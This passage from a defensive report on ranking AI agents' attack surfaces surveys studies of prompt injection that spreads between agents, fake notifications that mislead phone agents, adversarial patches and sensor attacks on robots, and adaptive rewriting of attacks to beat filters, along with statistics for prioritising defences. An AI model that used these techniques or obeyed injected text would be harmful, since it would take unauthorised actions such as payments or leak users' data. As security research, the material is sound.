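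They also conclude that some weaknesses exist only in agents, because these attacks succeeded with requests that had failed against the model alone. That conclusion is less secure because the attacker had already made four attempts at each request on the model alone and then had five more on the agent, so some requests may have needed only more attempts. The study covers only one application. Attacking a single action doesn't show whether its harmful output would have affected the next one, so AgentSeer is better at finding actions that are easy to attack than at measuring how far an attack would spread.

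### Spread between agents

When one agent hands work to another, an attack can pass along with it and then on to a third agent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two early demonstrations. In Agent Smith, an altered picture in one agent's memory spread as simulated agents interacted in pairs. Prompt Infection used text that copied itself from agent to agent.

Researchers measure this spread much as epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) counts hops, so an agent infected directly by the attacker's material is at hop 1, and an agent infected by that agent's work is at hop 2. It also distinguishes agents whose memory contains only the attacker's goal from those whose memory contains enough to pass the attack on. It treats a chain as unfinished if the experiment ends within three time steps of the latest hop. Otherwise, short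 experiments would make attacks look less contagious than they are.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) measures the chance of infection separately at each hop between agents, because an attack that weakens as it spreads will die out. The agents in that study keep their files between sessions but lose their conversations, so an infection counts only if it gets into the files.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) shows mathematically that, when agents chat in pairs, the infected share keeps rising if a clean agent's chance of catching the infection is more than twice an infected agent's chance of recovering. If the chance of infection were 10%, the share would keep rising whenever the chance of recovery was below 5%. A defence could therefore help agents recover, perhaps by cleaning their memories, as well as block the attack. However, an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, found that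 defences against spread can make agents worse at working together.

Several agents can make the same mistake without an attack spreading between them. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues attacked a system in which a coordinating agent and six specialists answered questions about pictures. When they altered the pictures or questions, 58.8% of the failures involved several agents making the same or consistent errors, compared with 49.8% when they interfered with the agents' communication. If shared errors came mainly from messages, the second figure would probably have been higher than the first. More likely, several agents worked from the same altered material.

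An attack can also spread without appearing in any message. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that it may pass through shared memory or a stored skill. An attacker can also get a coordinating agent to call an unsafe tool even though the individual agents would resist the same request. Testers therefore need to record which component called which and what content passed between them.

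### Which channels do the most damage

ARE's weights show how often harmful content reaches an edge, and *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage it does there. The main test used a customer-service system in which five agents with different roles and records decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel with plausible false information, let the other agents work normally, and counted the attack as successful if a previously correct decision became wrong.

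The worst fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Attacks succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain, but only 10% when every agent could talk to all the others. In a separate test where all the agents debated the same question, the average success rate was at most 7%, because they could check each other's answers.

Li and colleagues then tried to identify the damaging channels without using any attack results. They removed each channel, or replaced its messages with empty filler, and measured how many ordinary tasks went wrong. They ranked the channels by combining this measure with each channel's position in the network. The top tenth accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random choice and 39.6% for the best possible choice. Ranking by position alone did little better than chance, at 16.9%. The ranking tests used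 three small open-weight models and 20 customer-service tasks, so the result needs confirmation on larger systems.

Other evidence supports the finding that an agent's position alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that spread from one compromised agent to others, which *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025) had named "agent cascading injection". One experiment kept the layout fixed and changed only the agents' roles. An attack that almost always worked with one set of roles became largely ineffective with another.

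For their main benchmark of 1,356 cases, An and colleagues also devised an index of how readily attacks spread. It averages the success rates for different compromised agents, giving more weight to agents further from the final answer. If an attack succeeded 60% of the time from an agent one step away and 20% from an agent three steps away, the index would be

(1/4 × 0.6) + (3/4 × 0.2) = 0.30,

compared with a simple average of 0.40. The index is useful for comparing whole systems, but it combines all the agents into one number and so can't identify the channel to protect.

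A good ranking of channels can make a detector cheaper to run. When Li and colleagues placed a detector of unsupported claims on the top fifth of channels, it prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% on randomly chosen channels. Putting it on every channel prevented only 34.0% and caused more mistakes on ordinary tasks. Better placement couldn't make up for the detector missing about two-thirds of the attacks.

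The most damaging channels were often the hardest to reach. When the agents formed a ring, attacks that put false information on internal channels succeeded about 70% of the time, but an attacker would first have to compromise an internal agent or intercept its messages. Attacks through customers' messages or records that users could edit succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. The records were more dangerous than the messages because the other agents treated them as facts. When the team limited the attacker to reachable channels and protected the highest-ranked one, the success rate fell from 16.3% to 10.4% in a system with a central hub but stayed at 4% in the ring.

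## Ranking cameras and other sensors

Some attacks reach an agent through a sensor that is working correctly. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports physical tests in which text placed in front of a camera misled the models more than 80% of the time. The camera recorded the text accurately, and a second camera with the same view would have done the same.

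A sensor attack falsifies a measurement. For example, a laser aimed at a lens can blind a camera to an object in front of it. A printed pattern designed to confuse the model is a borderline case, because the camera records the pattern accurately but the model infers something false from it, such as the wrong position for a robot's arm. Other sensors may contradict the false measurement, so the attacker may need to falsify several readings at once. One way to rank sensors is by how many readings the attacker would need to falsify.

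### The security index

Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson (2010), in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, turned this number into a security index. Leaving out random noise, their model of a set of sensors is

z = Hx.

Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of readings, and H is a table of numbers showing how each reading depends on each quantity. The control centre estimates x from the readings, calculates what the readings should have been, and raises an alarm if the real ones differ too much.

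An attacker can avoid the alarm by adding Hc to the readings, where c is any list of changes to the unknown quantities. The altered readings equal H(x + c), which is what untampered sensors would show if the true quantities were x + c. The security index of sensor k is the fewest readings an attacker must change to falsify sensor k without setting off the alarm. It equals the smallest number of non-zero entries in Hc, over all c for which entry k is non-zero.

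Suppose a packing robot has four scales and a thermometer. The unknown quantities are the weight of box A (x1), the weight of box B (x2) and the temperature (x3).

| Sensor | What it measures | Index | Smallest undetected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box A: x1 | 3 | Sensors 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Box A again: x1 | 3 | Sensors 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Both boxes: x1 + x2 | 2 | Sensors 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Box B: x2 | 2 | Sensors 3 and 4 |
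| 5 | Temperature: x3 | 1 | Sensor 5 |

In this case,

Hc = (c1, c1, c1 + c2, c2, c3).

The attacker can falsify the weight of box B by adding 1 kg to sensors 3 and 4, since the readings will then fit a heavier box. Falsifying the weight of box A requires changing three sensors. The attacker must change sensors 1 and 2 by the same amount, then either change sensor 3 to match or change sensor 4 in the opposite direction. Nothing else depends on the temperature, so the thermometer is the most exposed sensor.

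Detecting a false reading is easier than correcting it. If the attacker adds 1 kg to sensor 4's reading alone, the alarm goes off, but the operator can't tell whether sensor 3 or sensor 4 is wrong. *Linear system security* (2017) gives a larger example with seven sensors, where an attacker needs to falsify at least five readings to escape detection but only three to prevent correction. A robot that can stop safely may need only detection, while one that has to keep moving also needs correction.

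### What the index assumes

Having many sensors doesn't guarantee a high index. In a small network that Sandberg and colleagues worked through, an attacker could falsify the estimate of one power flow by changing only two measurements, even though the estimate drew on four of the five. They also examined a standard test network with 54 measurements of 13 unknown quantities, which is more measurements than a power system would normally have. A simple measure of redundancy didn't predict how many readings an attacker would need to falsify, though greater redundancy did force the attacker to make larger changes in total.

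The index assumes a linear model, which only approximates a power network. A large change that would pass the check in theory may make the approximation fail and set off the alarm. The index also assumes that the attacker knows H and that the defender uses this particular check. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016) notes that even with those assumptions, the index is hard to compute in general, although the structure of power networks allows fast methods.

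The index counts readings but does not account for how hard they are to reach or how much harm they could do. A thermometer in a locked cabinet might be safer than two scales on an open network. For AI agents, a more serious problem is that a neural network combines its sensors in ways no fixed table H describes, and may not compare them at all, so testers have to attack the sensors and measure what happens.

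### Attacking one camera, then several

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, RDT and Pi0, on 13 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The robot had one overhead camera and one on each wrist. The attacker placed a small ball in the workspace, its surface pattern optimised to make the robot fail. The hard versions of the tasks added clutter and varied the lighting.

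Yang and colleagues then varied which cameras could see the ball. The table shows how far the success rate fell, in percentage points:

| Cameras that could see the ball | RDT, easy | RDT, hard | Pi0, easy | Pi0, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.3 | 31.2 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| Two | 26.1 | 24.7 | 31.2 | 26.9 |
| One | 15.8 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| Overhead camera only | 12.4 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 12.7 |
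| Both wrist cameras only | 17.9 | 16.2 | 21.3 | 17.4 |

Attacking one camera did nearly half as much damage as attacking all three, so two clean views gave only partial protection. The hard tasks make the full attack look weaker than it was, because the models failed about two-thirds of them even without the ball. With the ball in view of all the cameras, the models completed at most 8% of the runs on any task.

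Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack works better through the wrist cameras than through the overhead camera, probably because wrist cameras provide more critical information. But they compared two wrist cameras with one overhead camera, so the result doesn't establish which single camera is most vulnerable. Attacking both wrist cameras also did less damage than attacking two cameras did on average, so attacking the overhead camera together with a wrist camera must have done more. A tester who attacked only one kind of camera would miss this.

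The published results include no test with an ordinary ball, so some of the damage may come from having an extra object in view.

Which camera matters most may also depend on what the system uses the cameras for. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) attacked a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. In one case, the attack greatly changed the predicted wrist view but barely changed the views from two external cameras. The attack failed to falsify the estimated position of the robot's hand, because the external views are more informative about position. This one case shows that a large change in one camera's picture doesn't prove that the camera is a weak point.

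### Whether more cameras help

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared models with different numbers of cameras. They inserted a square patch covering about 5% of the image, with either random noise or an optimised pattern. For the two-camera models, they attacked both cameras, using a separate patch for each. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, the failure rates were:

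| Model | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| Pi0 | 2 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

A control is necessary because random patches also cause failures. For OpenVLA, random noise alone accounted for more than a quarter of the increase in failures.

The two-camera models resisted attacks better even when both cameras were targeted, but the second camera may not be the reason. Xu and colleagues point out that the models also differ in their training. Pi0 learned from wrist cameras from the start, while OpenVLA-OFT is adapted from OpenVLA, which learned mainly from a camera watching the whole scene. They suspect that OpenVLA relies too heavily on the appearance of robot arms, which would explain why many of the optimised patches resemble one. Adding a camera to an existing robot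 might therefore improve its resistance by less than the difference shown in the table.

A real sticker might also do less damage than these patches. Both cameras would see the same sticker from different angles, whereas the simulated attacker could choose the best pattern for each camera separately.

### From simulator to real robot

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) surveys 58 recorded attacks, 29 of which targeted perception or sensors. According to the survey, a physical attack has to work despite changes in viewing angle, distance and lighting, objects in the way, the robot's movement, and the camera's automatic exposure adjustments. An attack that works in a simulator may fail under these conditions.

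The ball attack kept most of its effect on a real two-armed robot. Yang and colleagues printed the ball and repeated five of the tasks. RDT's success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and Pi0's fell from 60.2% to 28.4%. In percentage points, these drops were about 82% as large as those on the same tasks in the simulator.

That comparison makes the real attack look weaker than it was, because the real robot also failed more often without the ball. RDT lost 59% of its normal successes on the real robot and 54% in the simulator. For Pi0, the losses were 53% and 51%. However, the team compared cameras only in the simulator, so it didn't test whether the same cameras are weaker on the real robot.

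In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the sensors themselves, using light, lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. Six attacks targeted cameras and two targeted microphones. The team simulated the effects using recordings from real equipment and earlier research, then used the simulator to find effective attack settings. They tried those settings on a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone, and report that the physical tests supported the simulated results. The damage varied with the task, the attack and the model.

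Ranking such attacks is difficult because they have no common scale of strength. Lu and colleagues tested each camera attack at weak, medium and strong settings, but a "strong" laser and a "strong" blur may not be equally hard to produce. Different settings could change which attack looked worst. The microphone had a simpler weakness. It was the robot's only source of spoken instructions, so, like the thermometer in the packing example, it could not be checked against another sensor.

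### When another sensor can expose the attack

A redundant sensor helps only if something compares its readings with those of the other sensors. In the ball experiment, the ball disrupted the models even though they received readings from the robot's joints as well as pictures.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) adds an explicit comparison between the camera picture and the joint readings. The software calculates from the joint readings where the arm should appear in the picture, then uses the model's internal representation of the picture to find where the model locates the arm. Some adversarial patches make the model detect an arm that isn't there, and others hide the real one, but neither kind changes the joint readings. A large mismatch between the two positions therefore indicates an attack.

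The team also tried two attacks meant to evade this check. One preserved the model's perception of the arm, and the other reduced the mismatch directly. Both did less damage than attacks that ignored the check, so the defence can help even when it doesn't raise an alarm. But it needs trustworthy joint readings and a correctly calibrated camera. It also checks only the arm's position, so it might miss a patch that changed only how the model perceived the object to be picked up.

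Driving systems often combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road might fool the camera, but lidar would detect no obstacle. Which attacks are easy depends on how the car handles this conflict. If it brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can cause a needless stop by fooling one sensor but must fool both to hide a real obstacle. If it brakes only when both detect one, the attacker can hide a real obstacle by fooling one sensor but must fool both to cause a needless stop.

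The camera and lidar therefore need a separate ranking for each harm. A system that learns how to combine them may follow neither rule, so a tester should attack the camera alone, the lidar alone and then both, measuring false stops and missed obstacles separately. The joint test matters because one object could deceive both sensors if its surface confused the camera and its shape confused the lidar. Both sensors would then give the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

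### What phone agents perceive on screen

An agent that operates a phone may receive screenshots, a text list of the items on screen, or both. These look like two independent sensors, but an attacker can affect both through the phone's own software. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, tested this on 61 tasks in an Android emulator. Their attack was a text-message notification falsely telling the agent that its task was finished, which appeared in the screenshot and the text list alike. The table shows how often it misled the agent:

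| Model | Screenshots only | Text list only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 29% | 59% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 75% | 11% | 81% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 26% | 34% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21% | 26% | 21% |
| Llava-OneVision-7B | 31% | 36% | 24% |

Receiving both inputs didn't consistently make the models safer. It helped Qwen-VL-Max and Llava, but GPT-4o and GLM-4V-Plus were much safer with the text list alone. These models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current phone agents.

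An agent could be misled and still pass a task. With both inputs, the notification misled GLM-4V-Plus in 81% of tasks, but the model's success rate fell only from 13% to 12%. Some tasks, such as turning on the Wi-Fi, were already complete at the start, so an agent that stopped immediately still passed. When Chen and colleagues corrected for those tasks, the model's success rate under attack was 3%.

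The team also exploited the time an agent takes to choose an action, which averaged about 3 to 12 seconds depending on the model and test. A notification could appear in about 1.2 seconds, so the agent might tap a screen that had since changed. This timing attack cut GPT-4o's success rate from 61% to 34% when it used both the screenshot and the text list, and adding the misleading message cut it to 20%. Both inputs were accurate when the agent received them, so comparing them wouldn't have exposed the problem. Checking the screen again just before each tap would probably help more.

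## Turning test results into a ranking

After measuring how often attacks succeed through each entry point, a firm still has to decide which one to protect first. Success rates don't settle this, because they measure ease but not reach or harm. Suppose the firm with the office assistant arrives at these invented figures:

| | Email | Web page | Tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 4% | 2% | 10% |
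| Attempts per month | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success in a month | 87% | 33% | 10% |
| Harm weight | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Expected monthly loss | 0.87 | 1.66 | 2.0 |

The harm weight is the damage from a success, measured in units of one successful email attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened to the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

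1 − (1 − p)^k.

For email, this is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. Multiplying by the harm weight gives the expected loss.

The tool description has the highest success rate per attempt, followed by email and then web pages. Email is the most likely to let an attack through in a given month, followed by web pages and then the tool description. The tool description has the highest expected loss and email the lowest. Expected loss is the best guide to what to protect because it is the only one of the three measures that includes harm, but it also involves the most guesswork. Simulated attacks provide only the success rates, so the firm has to estimate the number of attempts from its logs and judge the harm.

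Those guesses can change the order. One attack a month through a compromised supplier is a pessimistic assumption. If it happened once a year, the tool description's expected loss would fall to about 0.17 a month, moving it from first place to last. The calculation also counts at most one success a month, which makes sense if the attacker is after a single secret. If every success did fresh damage, the expected loss would be the success rate times the attempts times the harm weight, which is 2.0 for all three entry points.

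An entry point's share of the loss also doesn't show how much loss a defence there would avoid. Halving the success rate per attempt would avoid a loss of 1.0 for the tool description and 0.75 for web pages, but 0.23 for email. The email figure is low because, with 50 attempts a month, an attack that works 2% of the time still gets through in 64% of months. The firm should compare the avoided loss with the cost of each defence.

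### When attempts are not independent

In published tests, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan on a model from 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. For the newer Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Independent attempts would have given about 3% within 15.

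The likely reason is the same bunching seen in Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, since retrying doesn't help against a target on which the attack never works. Suppose email attacks on the office assistant work 40% of the time in one month out of ten, when the firm's settings suit them, and never work in the other nine. The average is still 4%, but the chance of a success in any given month is about 10% instead of 87%, so email's expected loss falls from 0.87 to 0.10. An attacker who learns from failed attempts raises the chance of a success, because later attempts become more likely to work.

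Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for differences between targets. They assume that each target has its own success rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N, the share of targets that have never given way is then approximately

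C × N^(−α),

where C and α are constants estimated from the test. A small α means that many targets are nearly immune, so extra attempts achieve little. If α is 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts the share of unbroken targets to a tenth.

Feng and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce harmful text. Using 100 attempts, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that a ranking can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a higher success rate than another after a single attempt, but a lower one after 15. The ranking of entry points could also change, so a firm should compare them at the number of attempts it expects attackers to make.

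Some harms, such as a fraud that takes five payments, need several successes in a row. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if every attempt works. This stricter count can also reverse a ranking. If attacks through one entry point always work on half of the tasks and never on the rest, while attacks through another work half the time on every task, both have a 50% success rate on one attempt. Over five attempts on the same task, the chance of at least one success is 50% for the first entry point and 97% for the second, but the chance that all five succeed is 50% for the first and 3% for the second.

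### Changing one part at a time

Expected loss can rank entry points, but it doesn't show how much each internal component contributes. To measure that, a tester can attack only one component, protect only that component while attacking the others, or remove it, and then see how the whole agent's attack success rate changes.

The evaluator experiment by Wu and colleagues provides figures for all three. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time through the main model alone, 8% through the evaluator alone, 36% through both, and 31% with no evaluator. The changes, in percentage points, are therefore:

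| Change | Main model | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only this part | +25 | +8 |
| Protect only this part | −28 | −11 |
| Remove this part | not possible | −5 |

The main model matters more on both measures available for it. Protecting the evaluator is better than removing it, if the firm can do so. Removing it helps only if the attack reaches it, because an uncompromised evaluator blocks some attacks. The effect of changing one part therefore depends on the condition of the others, and this dependence is called an interaction.

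One-at-a-time tests miss strong interactions. Here are two invented agents, each with parts A and B:

| What the attack reaches | Agent where either part is enough | Agent where the attack needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 40% | 0% |
| B only | 40% | 0% |
| A and B | 40% | 40% |

In the agent where attacking either part is enough, protecting only one doesn't stop the attack, so a tester who protects one part at a time might conclude that neither matters. In the agent where the attack needs both parts, a tester who attacks one at a time would find no weakness.

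The way a tester removes a part can also change the result. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studied attacks through an agent's memory. When the researchers deleted the tool for recalling memories, the agent sometimes searched its document store instead, and it did so in all 136 attacks that succeeded under those conditions. When they kept the tool but made it return nothing, the agent never searched the document store and no attack succeeded. Deleting the tool made memory look less important than it was, because the agent had a substitute.

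### Shapley values

The Shapley value accounts for interactions by measuring a part's effect in every possible combination with the others. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. For an AI agent, the gain is the attack success rate, and the parts that the attack reaches take the place of the people. If the attack reaches the parts one at a time, a part's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the success rate, averaged over every possible order.

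Wu and colleagues didn't calculate Shapley values, but simple arithmetic on their published rates gives them, assuming that the agent never pursues the attacker's goal without an attack. With two parts, there are only two orders:

| Order | Added by main model | Added by evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, then evaluator | 25 − 0 = 25 | 36 − 25 = 11 |
| Evaluator, then main model | 36 − 8 = 28 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
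| Average (Shapley value) | 26.5 | 9.5 |

The two values add up to 36 points, the success rate when the attack reaches both parts. Shapley values always add up to the total. The same calculation gives 28 points for the main model and 10 for the value function.

With n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every group S of parts that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of parts in the group, and v(S) is the attack's success rate when it reaches only those parts. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. The number of groups doubles with each added part, so five parts need 32 sets of tests and ten need 1,024. When a deployment has more parts, testers usually try only a sample of the groups.

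A Shapley value gives each part a share of the blame for successful attacks, but it doesn't predict how much a particular fix will help. Protecting the evaluator cuts the success rate by 11 points if the main model is still under attack and by 8 if the main model is already safe, and the Shapley value of 9.5 is the average of the two. With two parts, Shapley values also rank them in the same order as attacking each one alone, so the extra calculation can change the ranking only when there are three or more.

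The two invented agents show a more serious limitation. All their parts have a Shapley value of 20 points, but the agents need different defences. Protecting either part is enough in the agent where the attack needs both, whereas the other agent needs protection for both parts. A second number distinguishes them:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

The interaction is +40 points when the attack needs both parts and −40 when either is enough. For the main model and the evaluator, it is +3 points, or 6 tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance. A tester who reports Shapley values should therefore report interactions too.

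### Usefulness is not vulnerability

Several studies have calculated Shapley values for the parts of an agent, but most measure how much each part helps with ordinary work. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) ran an agent with different sets of tools and measured how closely each response resembled the response with every tool available. With eight tools, sampling cut the number of runs from 256 to about 130. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring one reduced it by 0.05, so the scores identified the tools that mattered for the answer. The method doesn't measure interactions between tools.

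These scores would be a poor guide to security. If the office assistant almost never used its third-party tool, the tool's score would be close to zero. But the tool's description is in every session, so an attacker could still use that description.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components, most of which were extra instructions in the prompt. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The table shows each component's Shapley value for performance, scored from 0 to 1:

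| Component | Questions that need research | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The value for tools is high partly because the tool instructions also told the agent how to submit its answer. The other components interact strongly. On the research questions, adding structured reasoning to an agent that had only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to an agent with tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

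Liu concludes that adding components one at a time is unreliable, but this approach would have worked on the maths problems Liu uses as an example. Liu claims it would stop at tools alone, with an accuracy of 0.22. In the published results, however, adding reflection to tools raises accuracy to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best result. The interactions between components are still a good reason for caution.

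The ranking of six combinations also changed considerably when Liu paraphrased the instructions, with rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.49 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, Liu's combinations mostly performed about equally well. A firm will therefore probably need to recalculate such values when it changes its model or prompts.

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compared each agent's usefulness with the damage it can do when faulty. They estimated each agent's contribution to four kinds of work, then inserted false information into the agents' output. The most useful agents generally did the most damage when the false information was moderate or severe, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. But some agents that contributed little could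 still make the system fail, because they controlled what happened next. Ranking agents by usefulness is therefore a reasonable first guess at which ones matter, but it can miss those that most need protection.

### Shapley values for attack success

In *MAStrike*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied Shapley values to attack success. They built simulated systems for finance, software engineering and customer management, in which several agents had to check a sensitive action before it went ahead. To estimate an agent's Shapley value, they replaced the output of different groups of agents with coordinated false answers and measured how often the harmful action followed. They tested every combination of the six agents that an attacker could compromise in the finance system, and a sample of 64 combinations in each of the larger systems.

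A few agents accounted for most of the risk, while most agents had values near zero. Which agents mattered depended on the task. For example, the agent that looked up transactions was critical for payments but not for other work. Two agents with high values weren't necessarily dangerous together. In an engineering task involving a leak of personal data, the data engineer and the agent that kept systems running both had high values but only a weak interaction.

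These results support ranking parts separately for each kind of task. Because the testers took over each agent's output directly, the values measure the damage after a compromise, not how easily an attacker could cause one. A firm would need to combine them with the likelihood of a compromise. In the larger systems, the testers sampled mostly small groups of agents, so the values might underrate an agent that matters only when many others have already failed.

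Even a ranking based on attack success may not show which attacks are most useful to a defender. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked ten kinds of jailbreak by how often they succeeded and by how much a model's safety improved when a defence used examples of them. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215. Role-play attacks never succeeded against the undefended model but were the second most useful for defending it, while the most successful kind of attack was seventh in usefulness. The test used one small model and one defence, and it compared kinds of attack rather than parts of an agent. A firm could make the same comparison for parts of an agent by trying each defence and measuring the loss it avoids.

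### How certain the order is

A test with too few attacks can easily put entry points in the wrong order. To distinguish a success rate of 4% from one of 2%, a tester needs about 1,140 independent trials at each entry point. This is for a test with the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and detects the real difference 80% of the time. The number of trials per entry point is

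n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen standards. Distinguishing 10% from 4% takes only about 280 trials. But for a resistant model with rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, the number rises to about 11,700.

Suppose the office assistant's true success rates are those in the first table and the firm runs 200 attacks on each entry point. In about 9% of such tests, more attacks would succeed through web pages than through email, and in another 6% the two would tie. The order by expected loss is even less certain. Web pages would rank above the tool description in roughly 30% of tests, although their true expected loss is lower.

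An entry point may be vulnerable even if every simulated attack on it fails. If n independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts a month would succeed at least once in more than a third of months. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what real attackers would try.

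Repeating similar attacks gives less information than the number of trials suggests. If a tester makes 20 attempts on each of 57 tasks, the total is 1,140. But results on the same task tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, those trials are worth only

1,140 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 240

independent ones. It is usually better to test more tasks than to repeat the same ones. Using the same tasks at every entry point also helps, because differences between tasks then largely cancel out.

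To show how uncertain the ranking is, the tester can draw tasks at random from the results, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test. The tester then recalculates the ranking and repeats the process a few thousand times. If the tool description comes first in 65% of the recalculated rankings and web pages in 30%, the two are close, and the firm can treat both as top priorities or run more tests on them. The tester can vary the estimated number of attempts in the same way, since that estimate may be less certain than the success rates.

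### Disagreements about harm

More trials won't settle a disagreement about harm. One manager may think a fraudulent payment is twenty times as bad as a misleading email, while another thinks it is fifteen times as bad. In the office assistant example, using fifteen instead of twenty would lower the expected loss for the tool description from 2.0 to 1.5, below the 1.66 for web pages.

If the managers disagree about the exact weight, the firm can calculate the weight at which the order changes, which is about 16.6 for the tool description if the other figures stay the same. The managers then only have to decide whether the harm deserves a weight above or below that. If all their estimates fall on the same side, the disagreement doesn't affect the ranking.

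Shapley values can accommodate different weights without new tests, because the Shapley value for a weighted sum of harms is the same weighted sum of the values for each harm. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this property and uses Shapley values to explain risk in simulated groups of agents. The firm could calculate separate values for data theft and fraud, then combine them using each manager's weights and see whether the ranking changes. The testers would need to record which harm each attack caused, not only whether it succeeded.

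## How rankings change when attackers adapt

A ranking of entry points holds only while attackers behave as they did in the tests. Suppose the firm installs a filter on the office assistant's inbox, and the success rate of email attacks falls from 4% per attempt to 1%. With 50 attempts a month, the chance of at least one success drops from 87% to 39%. An attacker who notices the filter can rewrite the attack until the filter no longer blocks it, which pushes the rate back towards 4%. The attacker can also send the same text more often, since 200 attempts a month at 1% bring the chance back to 87%, or put the text in a web page instead, which the filter doesn't inspect.

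Each attacker response changes a different part of the expected-loss calculation. Rewriting the attack raises its success rate, persisting raises the number of attempts, and moving elsewhere raises the number of attempts there. A test that allows for only one of these responses can make a defence look better than it is.

### Rewriting the attack

Two studies from 2025 measured the effect of rewriting. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on an agent that used the small model Vicuna-7B, and six of them on another that used Llama3-8B. It used 100 cases from the InjecAgent test suite, half aimed at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half at stealing data. In every case the attack text was already in a tool's response, so the agent always read it.

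Without a defence, the original attack text succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most defences lowered the Vicuna rate, and retraining the model on examples of attacks it had resisted lowered the rate to 12%.

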